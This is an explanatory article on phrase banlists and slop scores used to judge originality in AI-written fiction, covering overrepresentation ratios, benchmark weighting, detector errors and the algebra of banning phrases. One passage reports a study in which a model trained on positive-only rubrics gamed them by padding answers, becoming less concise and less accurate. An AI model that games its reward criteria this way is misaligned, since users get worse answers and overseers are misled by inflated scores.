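# Cliché Lists and Banned Phrases as a Test of Originality in AI Writing

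## Clichés, slop and criteria that subtract marks

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent prose that tends to sound alike. Developers, researchers and hobbyists keep lists of the phrases, character names, sentence patterns and plots that recur in it. Such a list, often called a banlist, can be used to score a text by subtracting marks for each listed item it contains. It can also be used to keep the items out of a model's writing, by blocking them with software or penalizing them in training. In both uses, people often treat a low count as a measure of originality.

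Counting clichés predates chatbots. *A Data-Oriented Model of Literary Language* (2017) used a collection of 6,641 clichés as one of several aids in predicting how literary a novel would seem to readers. NC-Bench's *Bad Writing Habits*, a current public benchmark, consists of faults to detect, including clichés, weak dialogue tags and the words and names typical of AI fiction. In the creative-writing rubric (a written set of grading criteria) shown in EQ-Bench's *Sample Outputs*, nine of the twenty-two criteria name faults, such as "Purple Prose" and "Unsurprising or Uncreative", and the rest name merits or overall impressions.

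People often call the listed material "slop", a word that can mean any low-quality AI content. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 experts to define it, and their answers included factual errors and irrelevance as well as style. Phrase lists deal with a narrower sense of the word, which covers only the words, phrases and patterns that language models use so much more than people do that readers notice.

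### How a model comes to repeat itself

A language model builds a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose a story has reached "The keeper's name was" and only three names are possible, with logits of 3 for Elias, 2 for Mara and 1 for Tom. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. In 1,000 such stories, about 670 keepers will be called Elias, although no single draw looks odd.

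The first set of logits comes from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human text. Later training shifts them. In preference training, people compare two responses and choose the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to those choices, then adjusts the language model to score well with it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, making preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. Because softmax is exponential, a small change in a logit can change the probability a lot. If training raises the logit for Elias from 3 to 5 and leaves the other two unchanged, the probability of Elias rises from 67 percent to 94 percent.

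Something similar seems to happen with ordinary vocabulary. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model continue the same scientific abstracts, one straight after pretraining and the other after further training that included DPO. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then showed people pairs of abstracts matched for length and content, one containing more of these overused words, and people preferred that one in 52.4 percent of about 4,000 choices. That preference is far too slight for any one rater to notice, but Juzek and Ward propose that training at scale amplifies it. The two Llama versions differ in other ways too, so the word counts alone could not confirm this explanation, but the experiment with raters makes it much more plausible. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion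 in LLMs* (2026) cites a related result: annotators tend to favour responses that the pretrained model already found likely, even when the answers are equally correct, so a reward model that captured their preferences perfectly would still favour conventional responses.

A rubric can also supply the reward in training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, explains that rubrics are attractive because many tasks have no answer that a program can verify, and a rubric breaks "good" into parts that a judge can check. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a strong model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. The model in training then produces 16 responses, a judge model grades each one, and an update makes the better-scoring responses more likely. Training this way increases whatever the criteria favour, including things nobody meant to favour.

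Such training usually narrows a model's range of choices. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a measurement by Yang and Holtzman of about 12 plausible next steps for pretrained models and about 1.2 after alignment training. Raising the sampling temperature, which evens out the probabilities at every step, does not restore the lost variety, according to work cited in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* reports cases in which a model's output is more varied than the human writing it should match.

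### Cliché, trope and tic

A cliché is an expression that has become worn out across a whole language. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) gives a typical working definition in its instructions to a model that counts clichés: "already-written phrases that have lost their impact and originality through overuse". "Her heart sank" is an example. How much a cliché weakens the writing depends on what the reader has read before. The Living Library's notice of *Clichés We Live By*, a 2026 book by Nana Ariel and Dana Riesenfeld, describes the cliché as an experience of déjà vu rather than a fixed, exhausted expression. Novelists also use clichés on purpose, for instance to show how a certain set of people talks, a point that *"Pale as death" or "pâle comme la mort"* (2015) takes from the critic Michael Riffaterre.

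Tropes are familiar story elements, such as the reluctant hero or the letter that arrives too late. TV Tropes, a wiki that catalogues them, describes a trope as shorthand that an audience understands at once, and reserves "cliché" for tropes that have become intrusive. Most good stories contain several tropes, so taking marks off for them implies a stronger claim about writing than taking marks off for dead phrases.

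A tic differs from a cliché in being overused by one system rather than by people in general. In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a tic as a recurring expression or pattern that is only weakly related to what the passage needs. They warn that frequency alone is not enough to identify one, since a technical term may need repeating and a reassuring phrase may suit a personal disclosure.

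The best-documented example is "Elias", the name in the softmax illustration above. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using five plain prompts such as "Write a story." They found that 88.3 percent of the stories contained at least one of just eleven words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2 percent and "Elias" in 26.5 percent, and 56 percent of the stories from Anthropic's model had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Yet "Elias" occurs only 2.7 times per million words in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, about one nine-hundredth of its rate in the generated stories, so no dictionary of clichés would include it. The repetition would bother someone who read forty of these stories, but a reader who sees only one has no reason to complain and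 may well enjoy it.

Hamilton and Mimno also searched the public training data of one of the models, OLMo 3. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used after pretraining contained any of the eleven words. The share was 3.0 percent in the data for the first stage, where the model imitates sample responses, 8.0 percent in the data for direct preference optimization (DPO), and 10.9 percent in the data for reinforcement learning. Even in these later stages, the words are far too rare for simple imitation to explain the output. It is unclear why so few examples have such a large effect. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that alignment may steer models away from adult content and copyrighted characters, which make up much of the remaining data, and towards harmless subjects such as lighthouses.

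In another case, where ChatGPT's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, the developer did find a cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that happened to score creature metaphors highly. OpenAI says a single "little goblin" could be charming. It became a tic because the models repeated it so often.

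### Marks for merits, marks off for faults

A positive criterion gives marks for a merit. A negative criterion takes marks away for something present in the text. The difference is easiest to see on a passage, here one invented for the purpose:

> Her heart sank as the ferry pulled out without her brother. She went back to the ticket window and sold his seat for the return.

The negative criterion subtracts two marks for a stock phrase for a feeling, and "Her heart sank" triggers it. The positive criterion adds three marks if a character does something unexpected and telling, and selling the brother's seat so soon and so practically meets it. The passage therefore scores 1. If an editor rewrites it as "She was sad when the ferry left without her brother. She went home," neither criterion applies and the score falls to 0. On a rubric with only the negative criterion, the same edit raises the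 score by two marks.

Negative criteria can work in several ways. Gunjal and colleagues call theirs "pitfalls" and phrase them positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so a response earns the marks only if it avoids the fault. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, uses the same phrasing but makes a confirmed pitfall a veto that cancels credit earned elsewhere. An evaluator who treats one cliché as a veto judges clichés much more harshly than one who deducts a mark for it.

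Negative criteria are easy to write and to check. An evaluator can write "contains *her heart sank*" before any story exists, and a few lines of code can check a million stories for it. A positive criterion such as "does something unexpected and telling" needs a reader, and automatic readers have been weak at this kind of judgment. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on 1,800 pairs of creative texts that people had ranked, matched for correctness and length so that only taste could separate them. Standard reward models agreed with the people 52.7 percent of the time and general-purpose model judges 53.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

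Training a model on a rubric that only awards marks can also make its answers worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions using criteria that all had positive weights. Judges who graded by the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise, relevant and factually correct. The evidence for the cause is only correlational, but the explanation is intuitive. If every criterion rewards including something, a model gains by including more. Subtracting marks for faults is an obvious way to counter this.

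People may also agree on faults more easily than on an overall verdict. Shaib and colleagues had three professional copy-editors mark bad passages in news articles and short answers. Between any two editors, 64 to 80 percent of the marked spans overlapped, but their agreement on whether a whole text was slop, in the wide sense, was close to chance. The overlap figure is weaker support for negative criteria than it first appears, because it isn't corrected for chance, and editors who mark a lot of text will overlap a lot anyway. The editors also agreed poorly on some of the labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.15 for structure, which covers repetition and formulaic patterns, and 0.75 for factual errors. They could agree that a sentence was bad and still disagree about why. Only criteria that name a literal phrase avoid this problem completely, because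 a program can check for them.

Writing criteria in advance also has a drawback. When Gunjal and colleagues replaced their prompt-specific rubrics with one generic list for every prompt, the trained model did worse. They attribute this to the generic items missing what each prompt required. Their tasks were medical and scientific, but a fixed list would probably work no better for fiction, where almost everything depends on context.

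### One story, a thousand stories, and human prose

"Original" can mean at least three things here, and phrase lists often run them together.

Originality can describe a single text. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) has readers mark expressions that are unusual or surprising in the context of the passage, such as "as if the tables have become heavier since she walked in". This judgment does not depend on what other stories the same author or model has written.

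Variety is a property of a collection, so even a close reading of one story can't measure it. A lighthouse story can be excellent on its own and still belong to a collection that fails because it contains ten thousand of them. Quality can even rise as variety falls. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which help from AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

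Likeness to human prose is a third target, and measuring it requires a baseline of human writing. Juzek and Ward had models continue abstracts and used the real second halves as their baseline. Human writers use clichés, so a model that never produced one would be less like them. A model whose stories varied more than people's would also miss this target, though it would do very well on variety.

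A typical banlist involves all three. Its maker picks phrases by comparing models' writing with people's, which concerns likeness. A program then counts those phrases in one text at a time, and someone reports the total as a measure of creativity. Each step is reasonable by itself, but a phrase that models overuse may be fresh in a particular story, and a story with no listed phrases may repeat one the model has already written.

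The value of a banlist depends partly on what a model writes in place of the banned phrases. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) uses the term "balloon effect" for the worry that suppressing one expression makes a model use another more often. In the paper, a ban on the name Elara led to more characters called Hemlock. The paper also predicts, but has not tested, that a ban on "shimmer" would lead to more uses of "glimmer". An expression that becomes overused in this way is a replacement tic. Banning a model's habits may make its writing more original, or it may lead to new habits that make the list out of date.

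Even if no new clichés replaced the banned ones, it would still be unclear whether a score based on the absence of clichés measures originality at all.

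## How a phrase list becomes a score

To mark stories down for stock phrases, an evaluator has to choose the phrases and then turn their counts into a score. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-documented method for choosing them. The researchers built their lists to suppress the phrases, either by blocking them while a model writes or by training the model further, but an evaluator can use the same lists for scoring. Samuel Paech, the first author, also created EQ-Bench and its slop score.

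### Finding the phrases

Paech and colleagues gave each model writing prompts from Reddit and collected 2,000 outputs. A program then removed small words such as "above" and "a" and counted the remaining words, bigrams (two-word runs) and trigrams (three-word runs). The phrase "voice barely above a whisper" therefore appears on the lists as "voice barely whisper".

Counts alone would mostly turn up words that are common in any story. The program therefore divides how often the model uses a pattern $p$ by how often people use it, which gives the overrepresentation ratio:

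$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

Suppose a model writes 2,000 stories totaling 1.5 million words and uses "shimmered" 900 times, or 600 times per million words. If people use "shimmered" 0.2 times per million words, the ratio is 600 divided by 0.2, or 3,000. These numbers are invented, but Paech and colleagues report a similar ratio, 2,882, for "shimmered" in the stories of gemma-3-12b, a small Google model.

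Paech and colleagues took the human frequencies for single words from wordfreq, a software library that lists how common words are in general English. For bigrams and trigrams, they counted phrases in a collection of Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg.

Paech and colleagues call the 120 words, 40 bigrams and 40 trigrams with the highest ratios a model's "slop fingerprint". To qualify, a pattern must appear in responses to at least three different prompts. Otherwise, a character's name repeated throughout one long story could make the list.

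Models from the same family have similar fingerprints, and some habits are nearly universal. Paech and colleagues compared 67 models and found "flickered" on 98.5 percent of their lists (all but one) and "voice barely whisper" on 68.7 percent. In some models the repetition is easy to notice even without a baseline. One version of Mistral Small produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts.

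A benchmark usually needs one list for all models. *Slop Forensics Toolkit* (Paech) makes one by merging the profiles of several models. Every model is then scored against the same list, but the list is likely to penalize models most if they resemble the ones it came from, and it may miss the tics of a more unusual model.

The prompts also affect the list. "Containment" was on 77.6 percent of the 67 lists and "addendum" on 74.6 percent, probably because several prompts asked for stories in the form of secret laboratory files, a popular genre online. If so, these words reflect the prompts more than the models' general tendencies, and the three-prompt rule wouldn't remove them.

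### Why rare words come out on top

The highest ratio Paech and colleagues report is for the name "Elara", which gemma-3-12b used 85,513 times as often as people do. The ratio is this high mostly because the name is so rare in human writing. If the model writes "Elara" once in every thousand words, people must write it only about once in 86 million words to produce that ratio. If the human texts had contained the name twice as often, which might take only a few more mentions, the ratio would have dropped to about 43,000 without any change in the model's stories.

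A common word can have a much lower ratio even if the model uses it just as often. If people write "whispered" 50 times per million words and the model writes it 1,000 times, the ratio is only 20. Yet someone reading the model's stories meets "whispered" as often as "Elara", and the excess over human usage is almost the same, 950 uses per million words compared with about 1,000. The ratio is therefore useful for finding words that help identify a model's writing, but it is a poor measure of how much repetition a reader encounters.

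The same problem affects whole constructions. Paech and colleagues found that some models write "It's not X, it's Y" sentences 6.3 times as often as people do. That ratio is far smaller than 85,513, but the construction can appear in any story, whatever the characters are called.

If a phrase never occurs in the human texts, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. Paech and colleagues therefore set separate quotas. For a 2,000-item banlist, they take 1,520 patterns that occur in the human texts and 480 that don't, so almost a quarter of the list has no ratio. Many of those 480 are probably real tics, but some may be harmless phrases that a larger collection of human writing would have contained.

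The em dash is an extreme example. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) compared 18 models with human emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages from before ChatGPT. The emails and tweets contained no em dashes, so the ratio is undefined for those two genres. The models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per thousand words. The paper notes that the gap may partly reflect typography and the age of the texts. A baseline of published novels would have contained plenty of em dashes.

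Even a large enough baseline can be the wrong kind of writing. "Muttered" was on 82.1 percent of the 67 lists, "nodded" on 73.1 percent and "whispered" on 68.7 percent. These words are ordinary in fiction, where people often talk and react to each other, but much rarer in news or online discussion. Because the single-word baseline is general English, a good human novel would probably seem to overuse them too. The trigram lists have less of this problem because Paech and colleagues compared trigrams with stories and books.

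### EQ-Bench's slop score

EQ-Bench measures slop in two places. Its Creative Writing v3 leaderboard has a Slop column, which it describes as the frequency of words and phrases that language models typically overuse. There is also a separate Slop Score, which adds sentence patterns and which, according to Wu and colleagues, covers both creative writing and essays. *Output-Space Search* (2026) gives its weights:

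$$S = 0.60\,W + 0.25\,C + 0.15\,T$$

$W$ stands for listed words, $C$ for contrasts of the form "not X, but Y", and $T$ for listed trigrams. A higher score means more slop. The word and trigram lists are fixed. To find contrasts, the program searches the text with a regular expression, a formula describing a pattern of characters, then checks the parts of speech to remove some false matches.

How much a single "flickered" raises the score depends as much on how the program rescales the rates as on the 60 percent weight. *Slop Score Analysis*, a tool that runs a version of the score, shows a sample result for a 2,116-word text with 3.31 listed words per thousand words, 0.29 contrasts per thousand characters and no listed trigrams. Applying the weights directly to those rates would give about 2.1, but the reported score is 6.26, so the program must rescale the rates first.

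The same tool gives rough typical scores of about 10 for human writing, 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the upper 40s for GPT-4o and the upper 70s for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models are now old. The human figure is the most useful, because it shows that ordinary human writing doesn't score zero. *SLOP Detector*, another tool with the same three weights, comes with a warning that it is not a general-purpose AI detector, but its scale labels scores from 60 to 80 "Likely AI-generated". The list can't support that conclusion about any single text, because some people also like to use words such as "tapestry".

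The slop count does not directly affect a model's rank on the Creative Writing leaderboard. *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide that quotes EQ-Bench's own pages, lists Slop as an auxiliary metric, along with repetition and vocabulary. The ranking comes from a judge model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Each model being ranked writes three responses to each of 32 prompts, chosen to expose weaknesses in areas such as humour and romance. The judge scores these 96 pieces against a rubric to give each model a provisional rating. It then compares pieces by similarly rated models in pairs, giving larger wins more weight, and the results produce an Elo rating like those used in chess.

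Clichés can still affect a model's rank through the judge. One of the nine criteria in the pairwise comparison is "Avoids cliches in characters, dialogue & plot", and two others concern showy vocabulary and gratuitous metaphor. But the judge is itself a language model, and the guide lists a possible bias toward typical AI phrasing among those that EQ-Bench doesn't control for. A model might therefore rank higher because of the same phrases that raise its Slop score.

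### How much the weights decide

A composite score can depend heavily on its weights, as SlopBench shows. Roongta and colleagues had the 18 models complete 112 everyday writing tasks, up to ten times each. They weighted excessive length at 35 percent, repeated openings at 30 percent, unvarying paragraph lengths at 20 percent and stock constructions at 15 percent. They chose these weights themselves rather than deriving them from readers' judgments.

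The paper also reports results for 500 random sets of weights. Mistral Large had the worst score in 97 percent of them, so that result depends little on the weights. Kimi K2.6, which came out best under the paper's chosen weights, did so in only 58 percent of the random sets, and no set reproduced the full ranking. The project's website uses a different formula, in which visitors' votes count for 40 percent of the score. It ranks Muse Spark 1.1 as the cleanest of the 18 models, while the paper ranks it seventeenth. A model's position in the middle of either table depends mostly on the formula.

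The part of SlopBench that resembles a phrase list works much like a checklist of stock constructions a model overuses, with little information about how much it overuses them. Under the formula, a construction scores 0 if the model uses it no more than people do, and the score rises steadily to 100 at three times the human rate. But across 64 combinations of construction and genre, 33 scored 0, 15 scored 100, and only one fell in between on the sliding scale. The rest either dropped out or received a flat 50 because the human texts never used the construction.

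### Rules written by hand

Some lists start with phrases that annoyed one reader. In *LLM cliché highlighter*, Willison (2026) describes getting frustrated with an article full of phrases like "no fluff, no filler, no jargon" and having Anthropic's Fable 5 write a program that highlights ten such patterns. A list like this is quick to make and catches patterns that a count of single words would miss, but it depends heavily on what one person has been reading.

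*Slop Guard* (Tramel, 2026) takes a similar approach on a larger scale. It is a linter, a type of program that programmers normally use to flag suspicious code. It scores a text from 0 to 100, where 100 is clean, and according to the project's page, *slop-guard*, it shows the exact words that lowered the score and the penalty for each. The page for a version in another programming language, also called *slop-guard*, lists rules for words such as "crucial" and "moreover", phrases such as "at the end of the day", and layout habits such as long runs of bullet points. Most of the rules are aimed at documents and essays, so a story with a clichéd premise, such as one about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, could still score very well.

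Tramel drew on an existing rubric for model judges, EQ-Bench's frequency data and Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing. Willison's program also uses the Wikipedia guide, and *SLOP Detector* is based on Paech's code. Several tools may therefore agree that a phrase is slop only because they copied it from the same source.

NC-Bench's *Bad Writing Habits* test scores each kind of fault in fiction under a separate rule. In one published run (NC-Bench, 2026), a chase scene by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100 percent for cliché density, AI character names, AI place names and most of the other rules, but 79.61 percent for AI word frequency. This shows a weakness in the test, because a rule that strong models pass perfectly can't be used to rank them, though one scene proves little about the model. The word rule is much harder to pass, with an average of 31.8 percent across 18 scenarios on NC-Bench's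 *AI-ism word frequency* page.

A model can also do well on these rules without being one of the better writers, at least by NC-Bench's own measure. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite ranks first of 118 models on NC-Bench's *AI-isms* leaderboard, with 93.39 percent, but scores 82.35 percent for creative writing overall. The reasoning version of GPT-5.4 ranks third on AI-isms, with 91.56 percent, and scores 91.17 percent for creative writing. Because the creative-writing score includes the AI-isms score, the two models must differ even more on the other parts.

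### Asking a model to judge

A model judge could in principle detect things that no list contains, such as a worn-out plot written in fresh words or a character in a comedy who speaks in clichés on purpose. The rubric that Tramel borrowed from was written for such a judge and covers five areas, including tone and formulaic structure. Tramel chose fixed rules instead because model judges are slow, cost money and can give different answers to the same question. Using a language model to spot the habits of language models is also somewhat circular.

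The evidence so far gives little reason to trust these judges with negative criteria. Shaib and colleagues found that even capable reasoning models could not reliably identify slop in the broad sense. *Beyond Correctness*, discussed in the previous section, found general-purpose judges only slightly better than chance at judging taste. Surge AI, which runs a rival leaderboard with human judges, reports that EQ-Bench's judge agreed with expert writers as little as 43 percent of the time. Surge has an interest in that result, and 43 percent is the worst case, but it is consistent with the other two findings.

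These studies mostly tested verdicts on whole texts. A judge might do better with a narrow question such as "Does the narrator state an emotion outright?", which only requires finding something on the page. But as the question gets narrower, the judge loses its advantage over a program that searches for phrases.

### What pattern matching misses

In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) tested how well a simple program can detect the pattern "not X, but Y". Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting oneself, often for effect, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation". Two people labelled 206 Italian passages of about 150 words each, 180 by human writers and 26 by models, and Boggia compared their labels with the program's output.

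The detector's precision (the share of its hits that were real examples) was 0.82 on model text but only 0.17 on human text, where people mostly used the same words for plain contrasts, such as "not on Monday but on Tuesday". The detector also missed about half of the real examples. In speech it missed six out of seven, usually because the speaker had marked the correction with a word like *cioè* ("that is"), which the detector didn't search for. The precision figure for model text rests on only 26 passages, and the two labellers often disagreed (chance-corrected agreement was 0.35), but the gap between 0.82 and 0.17 is very large.

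These errors distort the overrepresentation ratio. Suppose the detector flags ten hits per 10,000 words in both model and human text. The apparent ratio is 1, so the model looks normal. But at these levels of precision, 8.2 of the model's ten hits are real, compared with 1.7 of the human ones. If the detector misses real examples equally often in both, the true ratio is about 4.8.

### Different genres, different rates

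Boggia then used an English detector to compare three sizes of Anthropic's Claude with human writers in seven genres. The table gives uses per 10,000 words. The index is an overrepresentation ratio, the models' rate divided by the human rate for the same genre. The last column gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if models and people wrote alike.

| Genre | Human | Models | Index | p |
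|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstract | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essay | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

The models used the construction about twice as often as people did in speeches, but about a fifth as often in informal answers to questions. Both results are uncertain because the model samples contained only 17 to 28 passages per genre, and Boggia ran seven tests without correcting the p-values. A strict threshold for that many tests would be about 0.007. The human speeches are by people such as Lincoln and Jefferson, so some of the difference in speeches may be due to the period in which they were written.

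The English detector has no validation of its own either. If it shared the Italian one's imbalance, the true index for oratory would be nearly 11, and the index for informal answers would rise from 0.16 (before rounding) to about 0.8. The overuse would be much larger, and most of the underuse would disappear. The finding of underuse in informal answers is therefore less certain than the finding of overuse in oratory.

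The case for scoring by genre is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on the models. Among the human texts, the measured rate runs from 1.2 uses per 10,000 words in encyclopedic prose to 17.2 in argument, where the sample is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. If an evaluator penalized every text with a rate above 10, *On Liberty* would lose marks, while an encyclopedia entry with eight times the normal rate for its genre would pass. Paech and colleagues likewise warn that their lists are specific to a domain, and that professional writing would need its own list.

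In fiction, the choice of baseline can even reverse the result. Paech and colleagues found that some models greatly overused a version of this construction in creative writing, and it accounts for a quarter of the weight in the Slop Score. The models Boggia tested used it less than the human baseline, Arthur Conan Doyle, although that difference could easily be due to chance. The two studies used different models, detectors and human texts, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But someone building a benchmark that compared models only with Conan Doyle would have little reason to penalize the construction.

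Most phrase scores also ignore underuse. SlopBench gives the same score of 0 to a model that matches the human rate and to one that never uses the construction. EQ-Bench's Slop Score goes further, since every listed word that a writer removes lowers the score, even when the text is already below the human level of about 10. Boggia proposes a measure that counts errors in both directions. It averages the size of the logarithm of the index over $n$ genres:

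$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{g=1}^{n} \left|\ln \frac{D_g}{H_g}\right|$$

$D_g$ is the model's rate in genre $g$ and $H_g$ is the human rate. The logarithm treats twice the human rate and half the human rate as equally large errors, and a perfect match in every genre gives $E = 0$. The plain average of the seven indices in the table is 1.2, which makes the models' rates look almost human, but $E$ is 0.63, or an error of a factor of about 1.9 in a typical genre. Small samples inflate $E$ because random errors in opposite directions no longer cancel, so the real factor may well be lower.

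Whether underuse should count against a story depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it measures likeness to human prose, underuse clearly should count against the story. If it measures originality, the score should neither fall nor keep improving as the count drops below the human rate, because leaving the construction out makes a story neither less nor more original.

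## Theory: where the probability goes when a phrase is banned

When software blocks a stock phrase or training penalizes it, the probability it loses moves to other wording, because probabilities add up to 1. Simple algebra shows where that probability goes in the ideal case, and why a ban can lead the model to overuse another phrase instead.

### Blocking a phrase outright

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a model gives to a continuation $y$, such as a name for a character. If software removes a set $B$ of banned continuations, the rest add up to only $1 - p(B)$. Dividing by that amount brings the total back to 1:

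$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1 - p(B)} \quad \text{for } y \notin B$$

Banning a phrase raises the probability of every remaining continuation by the same factor, so one that was twice as likely as another before the ban is still twice as likely afterwards. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a chatbot that must never curse. The probability of every text without a curse word is multiplied by the same constant.

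In an invented example, a model names its heroine Elara 40 percent of the time, Lyra 20 percent, Kael 10 percent, and each of thirty other names 1 percent. A developer bans the most common name, looks at the new results, and then bans the name that is now most common. The last column of the table gives the chance that two characters drawn at random share a name, which is the main measure in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. All figures are percentages.

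| Banned so far | Elara | Lyra | Kael | Each other name | Two share a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 21 |
| Elara | 0 | 33 | 17 | 1.7 | 15 |
| Elara, Lyra | 0 | 0 | 25 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Elara, Lyra, Kael | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 3 |

The first ban, which removes Elara, raises Lyra's probability from 20 to 33 percent, so Lyra becomes the new tic and readers would soon tire of it too. The third ban solves the problem only because the remaining thirty names are equally likely.

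Most distributions don't end in such a flat tail. If $p_k$ is the original probability of the $k$-th most likely name, then after $m$ bans the new leader has a share of

$$\frac{p_{m+1}}{p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + p_{m+3} + \dots}$$

If each name is half as likely as the one before it (50 percent, 25, 12.5 and so on), the most likely name still allowed always has a 50 percent share, however many names are banned. If the probabilities of 1,000 names fall more gently, in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the most likely name starts at 13 percent, and banning the top twenty leaves the next one with 1.2 percent.

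A single ban can increase repetition. If Lyra had started at 35 percent, banning Elara would have raised Lyra to 58 percent, above Elara's original 40.

The effect on a story also depends on how much of it the software regenerates. The sampler that Paech and colleagues built goes back to the point where a banned phrase began and chooses another wording there. A simpler filter discards the whole text and starts again, which also makes subjects that often appear with the phrase less common. Suppose half of a model's stories have a scene in which a frightened character speaks, and 80 percent of those stories contain "voice barely above a whisper". Replacing only the phrase leaves the scene in about half of the stories. Discarding every story that contains the phrase leaves the scene in about 17 percent of those that remain.

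Asking a model in the prompt to avoid certain phrases is different again, because the request itself changes $p$. *Character-Name Concentration* gave 20 models lists of their own 20 most frequent names and told them to avoid those names. Llama 3.3 70B had named its characters in only 12 percent of its stories. With the banlist, it named them much more often, using "Zorvath" 78 times and "Zephyrine" 73 times. The chance that two of its characters shared a name rose from 2.8 to 8.1 percent. Removing 20 names from a distribution can't explain why the model named its characters more often.

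### Penalizing a phrase in training

A developer who trains against a banlist usually subtracts marks for each listed phrase. Let $n(y)$ be the number of listed phrases in a text $y$, and $\lambda$ the penalty for each one. If this penalty were the whole objective, a model could get a perfect score by writing the same clean sentence forever. Many training methods therefore add a charge for moving away from the original model. The charge is a number $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

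$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if the new probabilities $q$ equal the old ones, and it grows as $q$ gives more probability to texts that were unlikely under $p$. In the names example, the divergence is $\log(1/0.20)$, or about 1.6, if the model always chooses Lyra, and $\log(1/0.01)$, or about 4.6, if it always chooses the same rare name.

Training then aims for the $q$ that maximizes the average score minus the charge. The two parts fit under one logarithm:

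$$J(q) = -\lambda \sum_y q(y)\,n(y) - \beta\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\beta \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)\,e^{-\lambda n(y)/\beta}}$$

Apart from a constant, the last sum is itself a KL divergence, between $q$ and the expression in the denominator scaled to add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible $q$ is

$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(y)\,e^{-\lambda n(y)/\beta}$$

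where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $\lambda$ is twice $\beta$, each listed phrase cuts a text's weight to 13.5 percent of what it was. A penalty of this size on Elara reduces the name from 40 to 8 percent and raises Lyra from 20 to 31. As $\lambda$ grows, the result approaches that of an outright ban.

For two clean texts $a$ and $b$, $n$ is zero, so the penalty drops out:

$$\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$$

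If a model before training is a thousand times more likely to write a particular dull story than a particular original one, and neither contains a banned phrase, training leaves that ratio unchanged, however large the penalty. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any two texts with equal rewards and shows that reducing $\beta$ doesn't change their relative odds. In a small simulation in the paper, one correct answer began about 15 times as likely as another and kept that lead to the end.

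The penalty can still raise the average originality of a model's stories if stories with listed phrases tend to be less original. Suppose 60 percent of the stories contain a listed phrase before training, and readers find 5 percent of those original, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Readers then find 7 percent of all the stories original. Removing every story with a listed phrase raises that to 10 percent, the most any penalty can achieve. If readers find both kinds of story original equally often, the penalty doesn't raise the average.

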